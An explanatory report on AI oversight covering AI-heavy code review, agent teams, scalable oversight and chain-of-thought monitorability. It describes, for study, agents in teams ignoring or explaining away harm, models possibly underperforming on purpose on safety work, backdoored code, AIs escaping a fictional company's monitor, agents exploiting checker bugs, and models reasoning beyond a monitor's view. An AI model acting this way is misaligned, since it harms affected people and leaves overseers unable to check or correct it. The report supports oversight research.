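Firms cannot always add reviewing capacity just by hiring. In Chen and Stratton's data, people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews. A new engineer may be just as skilled but cannot do the same job until they have learned the system. If the code changes faster than newcomers can learn it, extra reviewers do not restore the old standard of review, and the company faces a new kind of situation.

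Another option is to limit how much work reaches reviewers. By June 2026, AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests (proposals to change shared code) a month on GitHub, a site where many programmers store and review code. Ghostty, an open-source project, automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for. This protects reviewers but turns away some good work from strangers.

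### Comments in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues looked for the same strain in open-source AI projects, whose code and reviews anyone can read. They studied 224 organisations with 54,000 to 162,000 merged changes per quarter. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters to June 2026.

Human reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines fell to 36% of the early-2024 rate on changes with visible signs of AI use, and to 46% on changes without them. But people still reviewed most changes. The share that got a human review stayed at about 80% for changes without signs of AI use. It was typically eight percentage points lower for changes with such signs, but that gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally.

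Reviewers left fewer comments per line, but there was much more code to review. The typical regular contributor submitted about 2.8 times as much code as in early 2024 (183% more). With 36% to 46% as many comments per line, reviewers would have written between about the same number of comments as before and 30% more. This is only a rough check because the figures cover slightly different groups, but it matches what He and colleagues saw inside one company. People seem to be giving about as much attention as before and spreading it over much more code.

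Part of the fall may have less worrying explanations. AI may write longer code for the same job, and automated checks may remove small mistakes before a person sees them, leaving less to comment on. Bodkin and colleagues treat the comment rate as a reason to investigate, not as proof that people understand less.

The share of changes reviewed by a human fell most clearly among 42 accounts that used automation to submit at least 300 merged changes in a single quarter. It was about half in early 2024 and later fell below 30%. In a fixed set of active projects, it fell only to 40%, so part of the drop occurred because the mix of projects in the sample changed.

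### From approving every change to handling exceptions

Some teams no longer try to have a person approve everything. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), a post co-written with Morgan Westlee Lunt and Osmani, describes one such team's process. Osmani had once advised programmers to read everything. The team makes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Claude writes about 90% of the product's code. In Anthropic's separate main code repository, changes per day rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September, doubling roughly every five weeks, which is faster than any company could train reviewers.

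On the Claude Code team, Claude first runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change without seeing how the first arrived at it. Other agents then search for bugs in parallel and vote on one another's findings, and a separate security review can block the change. A classifier sorts changes by risk to determine whether zero, one or two people must approve them. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that some parts of the product, such as billing and the automatic updater, always require a person's approval. Anthropic's staff use each new version before the public does, and the team can quickly undo a change that causes trouble.

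The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who may be the author, without an increase in reverts or incidents. Between June and September, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If the number of changes had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would have risen by only a fifth.

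Anthropic's research is moving the same way. Bodkin and colleagues cite the company's figures for August 2026, when Claude led 26% of its research and development work and at least collaborated on more than 90%. On the scale, which Anthropic took from Epoch AI, Claude leads when it does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of that without understanding the result. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, says Anthropic has reached a stage where people step in only for exceptions and is moving towards one where Claude starts most of the agents itself.

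People may not even start each job an AI does. Anthropic staff told Willison that an internal agent called Claude Tag lands 65% of the product engineering team's changes. An engineer can tell it once to watch a channel for bug reports and propose a fix for each, and it will do so for as long as the channel exists.

Reviewing only the exceptions raises the number of changes a team can handle, but there is still a limit. If a classifier sends 5% of changes to people who can review 40 a day, the team can handle up to 800 changes a day instead of 40. At the growth rate of Anthropic's main repository, output would reach the new limit in less than five months. The team would then need more reviewers or a classifier that flags a smaller share of changes.

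A more serious limit is that the classifier may not flag some dangerous changes. People who review only flagged changes will never see these, however many reviewers there are or how long they spend. For these changes, reviewing only exceptions is different in kind from reviewing everything. The team can partly fix this by also reading a random sample of unflagged changes to estimate how often the classifier is wrong. If dangerous mistakes are rare, the sample has to be large.

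### Whether tests and AI reviewers can replace reading

There is a good case that automated checks can replace much of human review. People who skim hundreds of changes miss a lot, and some checks don't depend on a reader's attention. For example, running a test is a more reliable way to find out whether a payment program rejects an expired card than reading the code. Wang and colleagues think that what could go wrong and which check would best catch it matter more than whether a person read the code.

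AI reviewers also find problems that busy people leave alone. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that 16% of the company's proposed changes received substantive review comments before AI reviewed nearly all of them, and 54% did afterward. Anthropic sells this reviewer, and these percentages do not show how many comments were right. Still, neither He and colleagues' data nor the Claude Code figures show a rise in reverts relative to the number of changes as machines took over most of the reading.

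However, AI review may not save people much time. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) drew on interviews with 24 people at a large software company and a survey of 2,590. Developers liked AI review and thought it made their own reviews faster and better, but those who used it found it no easier to keep up with incoming changes. This is only an association, and developers with the longest queues may have been the most likely to adopt the tools.

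The main technical objection is that AI reviewers may all miss the same faults. Suppose each of five reviewers misses 30% of serious faults. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss a given serious fault only 0.24% of the time. If they share the same blind spots, all five will miss it 30% of the time, and adding a sixth copy will not help. Tests can have the same weakness, because an agent that misunderstands a request may write both the wrong code and a test that the code passes.

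paddo, a developer, found signs of shared blind spots in everyday work. In repeated trials on the same task, one Claude model failed the same two tests all four times, while a Google model always passed them. paddo's logs also contain 51 cases where a model from another company reviewed a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and 29 included a serious one. The numbers are rough, as paddo admits. A single large change accounts for 12 of the 29, and some of the bugs entered the code between the two reviews. The logs also do not show how many of the bugs a second review by Claude would have found.

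Using different models is therefore a better remedy than using more copies of one model, but it also has limits. On one of paddo's tasks, the models from every company failed. More review can also create work. On the Claude Code team, one change went through more than fifty rounds of AI review overnight, so the reviewer now stops after three rounds and prompts the author to reconsider the change.

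A low revert rate is evidence only about faults that somebody notices. A bug that crashes the program will probably lead to a revert within hours, but one that lets a customer read another customer's files may go unnoticed for months without raising the revert rate. If reviewers also miss this kind of fault, a team's figures can improve while the risk grows.

Tests also cannot replace what colleagues learn by reading one another's changes. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the Claude Code team accepts that nobody understands the whole program. Large software teams were often in that position before AI, but usually somebody understood each part. Other companies seem less confident. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers, sponsored by a company that sells AI review.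 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote, but only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as well as human-written ones.

### Teams of agents

Dividing work among several AI agents creates a further problem for reviewers, because every part can pass inspection while the whole is unsafe. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning AI Teams* by giving the same job to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight coders. All nine team members ran on the same model.

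In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, but a program that kept to the budget could treat only 14, so it would miss at least half the cases. The agents knew about both goals and had to choose between them.

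The teams generally made worse choices for the patients. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's programs caught a share of sepsis cases that was on average 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and five or less for the two weakest. On another task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. An operator therefore cannot predict what a team will do on its next job from how safely the model behaves alone or how a team of its copies behaves on one job.

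Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in bystanders who each leave it to others to help. Agents in teams were less likely to test whether the finished program was safe. When they did notice harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's job. It is usually good for an agent to keep to its assigned task, since rewriting other people's work without permission is dangerous too. But when all eight coders keep to their own tasks, none of them takes responsibility for the finished program.

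More review did not reliably help. The researchers tried having coders review one another, giving each coder a separate reviewer, and having the manager review everything. None of these closed the gap on the sepsis task, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models.

In the best remedy, the manager wrote down what the system had to do to be safe, and one coder became safety lead, with permission to change any part of the program. With both measures, the teams behaved about as safely as a single agent. A safety lead alone worked well with three of the five models but unevenly with the other two.

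All the models came from Anthropic, and the researchers chose goals that no program could meet all at once, so the gaps may be a different size in ordinary work. They also used the single agent's choice as the standard, although a hospital might prefer a different balance. Still, human overseers could face a similar problem. Someone who approves only the changes a classifier flags sees fragments, as the coders did, and may also assume somebody else has checked the whole.

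### How reviewers lose the skill

Reviewers who read less may also become worse at reading. The argument goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's paper on people who supervise automated factories and aircraft. Automation takes over the routine work that kept up people's skills, and leaves them to step in when something unusual goes wrong, which is when they need the most skill. Bainbridge added that the first supervisors of an automated plant can draw on years of running it by hand, but later supervisors won't have that experience.

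This creates a second loop alongside the growth in output. When there are too many changes, people read less, so they lose skill and knowledge of the code and take longer to review each change. In the queue model, this lowers the limit. Suppose 30 changes arrive every day and the team can review 40, but that capacity shrinks by 2% a month. The team will reach its limit in a little over 14 months even if output never grows. If output also grows by 3% a month, the team will reach its limit in less than six months, compared with almost ten if only output changes.

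The 2% is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure for people who review AI-written code. However, Bodkin and colleagues describe randomised experiments from 2026 in which Shen and Tamkin had developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI were worse afterwards at understanding the library's concepts, reading code and finding bugs, and were not significantly faster on average. This supports Bainbridge's worry about successors more than the worry about experts, because the developers were learning a new skill rather than losing an old one.

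The evidence about experts comes mainly from their own accounts. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that colleagues were losing "the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive, and admitted to barely looking at raw code. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realize they no longer know what they have been doing. But people who feel this way may be more likely to say so than people who feel in control.

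Whether a change in kind has taken place depends partly on whether people have lost the skill to review code. A company that has stopped reading its code can start again if it still has people who know how. If those people have left or forgotten how, and new recruits learned to program with AI from the start, hiring more of them will not restore the old standard. The change in kind could therefore happen long after a team stopped reading, and the team might discover it only when it tried to return to its old method.

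Lin and colleagues (2026), whose proposal Bodkin and colleagues summarise, argue that human oversight becomes empty when overseers' understanding falls below a minimum level, because they still approve the work but have no real basis for doing so. They suggest regular checks in which overseers explain the work without AI help. The organisation would act if their understanding had fallen too low. Bodkin and colleagues would go further and make passing these checks a condition of continuing development.

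Nobody has shown what the minimum is, or that there is only one. An engineer may understand the design of a payment system well enough to reject a dangerous proposal, yet be unable to find a fault in its code. Checks would therefore have to test each overseer on the particular decisions they make. Bainbridge's remedy was regular practice, at the controls or in a simulator. A software team could similarly have people read a few AI-written changes in full each week without AI help, including some with deliberate faults. This would leave less time for the queue, but the team would learn whether its reviewers can still find faults.

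## Overseeing a system more capable than the overseer

Regular practice can keep reviewers as good as they were, but the systems they review keep improving. Reviewers may therefore have to judge work they could not have done themselves. This becomes a new kind of situation for oversight if nobody at the reviewers' level can tell good work from bad.

### When judging is easier than doing

Someone who can't solve a hard sudoku can still check a finished one in a minute, because the rules specify exactly what a correct grid looks like. But a chess spectator who sees a grandmaster give up a queen can't tell whether the move is brilliant or a blunder without working out what follows, which is also what made the move hard to find. Code review often falls in between, because a reviewer can reject a program after finding one fault but can approve it only if confident that it has none.

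Scalable oversight methods are meant to let overseers supervise systems that outperform them, and many rely on judging work being easier than doing it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 graduates and multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams. Participants answered some questions directly, some after reading two people's attempts, and some after also reading two critiques of those attempts. In mathematics, their accuracy was 66%, 83% and 91% respectively, and each stage took about 15 minutes per question.

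Part of the gain came from having more people work on each question. A majority vote among five people who had answered separately was right 82% of the time, so the critiques added only about nine of the 24 percentage points. On civil service exam questions, they added about two.

The benefit was smaller still when participants judged a model that was better than they were. On an English test, participants scored 34% alone and the model Qwen2.5-72B scored 66%. Participants who judged the model's answers scored 67%. They scored 64% when the model also critiqued its own answers, and 72% when there was a further round of critique. They did far better than they did alone, but mostly not much better than if they had accepted the model's answers. The researchers had also left out questions that the model always got wrong, where an overseer is most needed.

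AI models that judged their own answers mostly didn't improve on them. On hard questions, a smaller Qwen model nearly always chose correctly when both answers were right, 56% of the time when only one was right, and 1% of the time when both were wrong.

### Oversight as a game

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to defeat it. They had AI models play both roles against one another and gave each model two Elo ratings, one for overseeing and one for resisting oversight. They measured general ability by each model's Chatbot Arena rating, which reflects how often people prefer its answers to another model's.

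The researchers expected skill at any game to follow a curve with a floor, a slope and a ceiling. Below some level of general ability, a player can't play at all, so small gains in ability make no difference, as with a toddler at chess. Above that level, skill rises in a straight line. A slope of 0.5 means that 100 more points of general ability bring 50 more points in the game. Skill stops rising when there is nothing left to learn, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. The researchers found all three parts in a simple game where players take turns counting up to 21.

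They then tried four games that resemble oversight more closely.

| Game | The overseer's job | Effect of greater general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers discuss and vote to find the one secret enemy among them | Both sides improve, the villagers faster |
| Debate | A judge reads three rounds of argument between two models and picks the right answer | Judges improve, debaters do not |
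| Backdoor Code | A reviewer decides whether a program contains a hidden harmful function | Attackers improve a lot, reviewers barely |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Monitors improve, the escaping AIs hardly at all |

The table gives the main result for Debate, but on one of the four question sets neither side improved much. The result for Backdoor Code is less alarming than it looks, because stronger attackers won more often only by getting more of their hidden functions to work. Reviewers found those working functions no harder to spot than the ones from weaker attackers.

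The slopes determine whether oversight improves or worsens as both sides advance. Suppose an overseer and a system start level in the game, so each wins half the time, and both then gain 400 points of general ability. If the overseer's slope is 1 and the system's is 0.5, the overseer pulls 200 points ahead in the game and wins 76% of the time. If the slopes are swapped, the overseer falls 200 points behind and wins 24% of the time. The gap in general ability stays the same in both cases, so that gap alone is not enough to predict whether oversight will hold.

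Stable oversight can start to fail when the overseer reaches its ceiling. If both slopes are 1, the overseer wins half the time as long as both sides improve together. Once the overseer stops improving, each further gain by the system lowers the overseer's success rate. That rate would fall from 50% to 24% over the system's next 200 points, even if the system improved no faster than before.

Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger in general ability than its overseer. At that gap, people would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven. The estimated success rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames, and they were lower for even stronger systems. Debate's rate is close to chance, since a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, whereas random play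 almost never wins the other games.

The estimates for a 400-point gap extend the fitted lines beyond the data, since the strongest model in the experiments had a general rating of 1377 and the weakest 1103, a difference of 274 points. The estimates also assume that neither side reaches a ceiling.

### Splitting a large gap into steps

The four estimates already allow for a possible remedy, in which people have a trusted model oversee a slightly stronger one instead of overseeing a much stronger system directly. If that succeeds, the second model becomes the trusted overseer of a third, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

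Suppose the final system is 600 points stronger than the first overseer, both slopes are 1, and the game gives overseers a 400-point advantage against an equally able system. Overseeing the final system in one step leaves the overseer 200 points behind, with a 24% chance of success. In three steps of 200 points each, the overseer is 200 points ahead every time and has a 76% chance at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance that all three succeed is 44%.

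| Steps | Gap at each step | Success at each step | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 300 | 64% | 41% |
| 3 | 200 | 76% | 44% |
| 4 | 150 | 81% | 43% |
| 6 | 100 | 85% | 37% |

Adding more steps eventually lowers the chance of success, because even a small step can fail and each one adds another chance of failure. Without the 400-point advantage, splitting the gap doesn't help. A single step would succeed about 3% of the time, and all three steps would succeed only 1.4% of the time. So small steps in capability make oversight easier only if the overseer has an advantage in the game to begin with.

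Engels and colleagues also consider what happens if people have to repeat the whole process regularly and a single failure means losing control for good. If each round succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of no failure drops to about half after 69 rounds. That takes about 34 years with a round every six months, but less than six years with a round every month. Faster development therefore shortens this time even if no single round becomes riskier.

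Games like these are weak evidence about real oversight. The models tried to defeat their overseers because the researchers had told them to, and a model that can write a convincing story about escaping may not be able to escape. The hidden functions only had to get past automated tests and an AI reviewer, and many would have been obvious to a person. In Debate, the two debaters argued against each other, whereas advanced systems might work together to mislead the judge. The researchers also did not test a chain of overseers directly, but calculated its success from single games, treating each step as independent. If one overseer passed on a mistake to the next, the true figure could be quite different. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages matter less than the finding that the slopes differ so much between games.

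### Weak judges and convincing answers

Researchers have also studied the problem without games. In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested whether a strong model could learn from a weaker model's answers without copying its mistakes, and found that the strong model could sometimes outperform the weaker one. This is plausible if the strong model already knows the subject and mainly needs to learn what people want from it, but less so if the weaker model always makes the same mistake, because training then rewards the strong model for repeating it.

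Debate has had mixed results. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues used weak AI models to judge stronger ones and found limited benefits across a broad range of reasoning tasks. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which Khan and colleagues had a single model argue for an answer that was wrong half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger models, so their accuracy fell as the models got stronger.

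Recchia and colleagues tested people in a more realistic situation, where the system is usually right. They gave each of 192 participants four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants answered each question, discussed it with GPT-3.5 and answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and it was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

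Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. They were right on 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong, but wrong on about 100 of the 576 it got right.

Overall accuracy is not the only thing that matters in oversight. If missing a wrong answer does twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, these participants did better than someone who accepted every answer. However, they did not deserve all the credit for the 72 corrections, because in 20 cases the model itself had generated arguments for the right answer during the conversation.

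A judge like this can go from useful to harmful as a model improves, even if the judge gets no worse. Suppose judges always catch 37.5% of a model's wrong answers and reject 18% of its right ones, roughly as in this experiment. If the model is right half the time, their review raises accuracy from 50% to about 60%. If it is right 90% of the time, the same review lowers accuracy to about 78%. Review stops helping once the model is right about 68% of the time. In reality, both rates would change with the model.

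More judges of the same kind would not solve this. If each judge independently catches 37.5% of wrong answers, and all wrong answers are equally hard to spot, a majority vote among nine judges catches only 22%. The majority is more likely than a single judge to accept the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Requiring all nine to approve would catch nearly every wrong answer but also reject more than 80% of the right ones. By the test for a change in kind, a majority vote by such judges has failed as a way to catch this model's mistakes.

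A different method, in which people read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it, may help somewhat. Half of the participants did this, and they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the study found no significant overall benefit.

In a second study, participants checked long answers from GPT-4 by doing research online. They became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. People who expect a system to be right may give more weight to evidence that supports its answers, so extra time for checking can make them more confident without making them more accurate.

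Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more hopeful experiment from 2022, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model beat both the model and unaided people. The participants probably did well partly because they knew things the model didn't. They could answer what they knew and leave the rest to the model. This works less well as models learn more, and it doesn't really help overseers judge answers that are beyond them. A review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 supports this explanation. When people were better than the AI system, the combination beat both, but when the system was better, adding a person usually made the results worse.

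The participants in Recchia and colleagues' study were not experts, and the models it used are now old. Newer models might explain their answers to a judge better, or they might only be more persuasive when they are wrong.

### A proof that nobody could read

A gap in ability does not always matter. For example, on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude. It is 17 million lines long, and reading it once at ten seconds a line would take more than 20 years of full-time work. But it is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

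A day later, volunteers had shown that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes what they had to show. The formal statement had to express the Riemann hypothesis, the code had to compile, and the theorem it proved had to match that statement exactly. Several independent programs then had to accept the proof.

None of these programs needed mathematical ability. Each step of a formal proof has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A longer proof takes more computing time to check, but Lean's kernel, the small program that applies the rules, does the same job however capable the proof's author is.

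Outsiders could repeat the work. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports compiling all 175,187 files at the University of Waterloo and finding that the theorems assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel also accepted them. Within five days, Anthropic staff and Claude had rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, and this version also passed.

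People had failed to check the original proof by reading it, and no number of extra readers could have certified it in a day. This was a change in kind, but people still knew that the proof was correct because another method of checking it was ready. This case is the best counterexample to the idea that overseers must lose control of work they cannot follow.

People still had to keep the checkers trustworthy. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026, as AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked. In response, Breitner built a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, and volunteers used it on the Riemann proof. So a checker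 can be weaker than an AI system at mathematics, as long as it has no bugs the system could exploit.

### What people still had to do

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people meant. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example using Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. An obvious way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A Lean expert would spot the mistake in two lines of code.

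Loeffler and Stoll published a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), 16 months before the proof appeared. The statement was part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it, so nobody had to rely on the system that wrote the proof to know what it had proved.

Other statements are much harder to check. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom announced that it had formally verified in October, relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. According to Xena, nobody its author had met claimed to have checked all the important definitions, and the strongest evidence that the statement was right was the proof.

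A proof can also come with code that proves a different statement. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed Lean's check could easily have assumed it did. Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, announced a public registry of Lean proofs partly because non-experts find it hard to confirm that the formal and informal statements match.

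People also want to understand why a theorem is true, and a checker can't give them that. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Alpöge released no paper explaining the proof in ordinary language. Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a guide, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November but still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Readers would have to trust the Lean code for those. Mathematicians may yet work out the ideas, especially from the shorter version.

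The Clay Mathematics Institute will not pay its $1 million prize for the Riemann hypothesis until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it. Formal verification is not enough under the institute's rules, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). The delay makes no difference to someone who only needs to know that the hypothesis is true, but anyone who wants to use the new ideas elsewhere, or to judge where the system's research should go next, needs to understand the proof.

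### How much work machines can check

Formal checking is quickly becoming routine in mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) compares two formal proofs. People took about 20 work-years to write the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about packing spheres, while Anthropic's AI wrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their results.

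Software can get some of the same protection. Lean's website describes how AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, uses Lean for Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. Engineers write a model of the program in Lean, prove that the model has certain security properties, and then test whether the real code behaves the same way. Because this match is tested rather than proved, a fault in the real code could survive if no test triggered it.

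A proof about software also covers only the properties that somebody wrote down. A bank could prove that its program never transfers more money than an account holds, but the program might still send the money to the wrong person. A proof about the sepsis program that teams of agents built could have shown that treatment stayed within budget, but not that the hospital was right to put the budget ahead of the patients.

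Wen and colleagues distinguish tasks where a computer can easily determine the right answer, such as mathematics, from tasks that depend on human assessment, such as business strategy and product design. They consider the second kind more common. Many jobs involve both kinds. For example, a computer can check the calculations in a plan for a new hospital, but not whether the town needs one.

AI is likely to advance fastest where its work is easy to check. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Overseers would then have their best tools where systems were most capable. But people will also use those systems for work that no computer can check. In November, METR's staff could still tell that the evaluations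 AI models had designed were not useful. Such judgements are easiest when the work is plainly poor, and they will get harder if later models produce designs that are mostly good but contain a flaw only a better researcher would notice.

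## Whether people can still see what a model is doing

When overseers can't tell whether a finished piece of work is sound, they can look at how the model produced it. For example, a model that submits a research design with a hidden flaw may have mentioned the flaw in its reasoning. Monitorability is the extent to which a monitor can catch a system doing something undesirable. The monitor is typically another AI agent, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

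### What overseers can observe

Each of the four sources of evidence that AISI names is useful only while models keep a certain property.

| What overseers observe | Why it is useful now | What could change |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, such as running a command | Seriously harmful actions usually look harmful | Models do subtler harm that looks like an honest mistake |
| Chain of thought | Models reason in readable text | Models reason without writing |
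| Internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it works | People can recognise some of the concepts in them | Models use concepts that people lack |
| Messages between agents | Agents write to one another in ordinary language | Agents exchange data that people cannot read |

UK AISI calls such properties contingent, because they hold for today's systems but might not hold for later ones.

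Watching actions provides a minimum level of oversight. A monitor can object to an agent deleting a company's files even if it doesn't know the agent's reasons. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) points out that when a model does poor work on a safety study, its actions may not reveal whether it did so on purpose or lacked the skill. The model's chain of thought might show which it was. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says reading the chain of thought could be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

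### Why models write their reasoning down

In July 2025, about 40 researchers from rival AI companies, universities and government described monitoring a model's written reasoning as a new but fragile opportunity. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gave two reasons why a model might reveal its reasoning. It may need to write out its reasoning to finish the task, or it may only tend to do so even when it could finish without it.

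Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass information through a stack of layers in one direction. To feed a result from a late layer back into an early one, the model has to write it down as text and read it again. A long enough chain of reasoning therefore has to pass through the text, much as most people need paper for long division. Models learned to write from human language, so people can usually understand what they write.

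This protection has gaps. The written part of the reasoning can look innocent while the rest happens inside the model, and some harmful actions take little thought. Korbak and colleagues also listed four developments that could make the text less informative:

- Reinforcement learning on a much larger scale, which rewards right answers whether or not people can read the reasoning.
- Training that grades the reasoning itself, for example to make it shorter or more polite.
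- Indirect pressure, because the same network writes both the reasoning and the answers that developers grade.
- New designs that reason internally instead of in text.

They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and take them into account when deciding whether to train or release a model.

### How well models control the text

One measure is how well a model can control its reasoning text when asked. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. The leading models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it.

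Larger models had slightly more control over their reasoning, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. It also fell more than tenfold while one small open model was trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI found the low control reassuring, since a model that can't keep capital letters out of its reasoning probably can't disguise its intentions there either. But OpenAI did not know why control was low or whether it would stay low, so it began reporting the measure for new models as an early warning.

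The warning came within six months, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, around 1,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models write). GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. These figures cover only question-answering tasks, so they are not directly comparable with the March range.

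The odds of success rose about elevenfold from the first model to the second and about eightfold from the second to the third, so the last step continues a very fast trend. It looks like a jump because multiplying the odds by a given factor changes the percentage most when it is near 50%. Three models are too few to establish a trend, though.

It is also unclear how much this measure matters. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) calls it an open question whether models with more control are harder to monitor. Monitors learned less from GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought than from its predecessor's, but OpenAI attributes most of the difference to the model writing less. Its reasoning was often short or nearly empty and left out the evidence a monitor needed. Most of the gap disappeared when the model wrote at length.

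### What makes models write less

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) looks for the causes. It separates a model's ability to work without written reasoning from its control over the text of that reasoning, because different parts of training affect each.

The first ability improves as perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a perplexity of eight means the model is as unsure about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Developers try to lower perplexity in pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, because better prediction makes a model better at nearly everything. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence of the link between perplexity and the first ability, and called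 on all leading developers to publish both figures for their models. Some changes to a model's architecture also help it work without writing out its reasoning.

Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. In March, reinforcement learning had reduced control in a small model that practised mathematics, but control rose during GPT-6 Astra's training. The effect depends on the model and the training, so developers may be able to change it. OpenAI is studying whether it can reverse the increase in future models. Giving up better pretraining would be much harder because it is a main source of general progress. In its November study, OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more capable.

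### The Institute's map of how oversight could weaken

AISI had already published a wider assessment, *Loss of Oversight*, in May 2026. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit groups and universities, and reviewed the literature. They concluded that the foundations of current oversight would probably erode unless somebody intervened.

*Loss of Oversight*, as summarised by Taylor (2026), rates the likelihood and severity of more than twenty ways in which oversight could weaken. The likelihood rating is the chance that a problem reaches a stated severity before AI fully automates AI research, with "likely" meaning 55% to 75%. The severity rating describes the damage to one source of evidence, such as the chain of thought. The top severity rating means that the problem would substantially compromise that source and leave no clear fallback.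 The ratings are the researchers' judgements and do not cover systems far beyond human ability.

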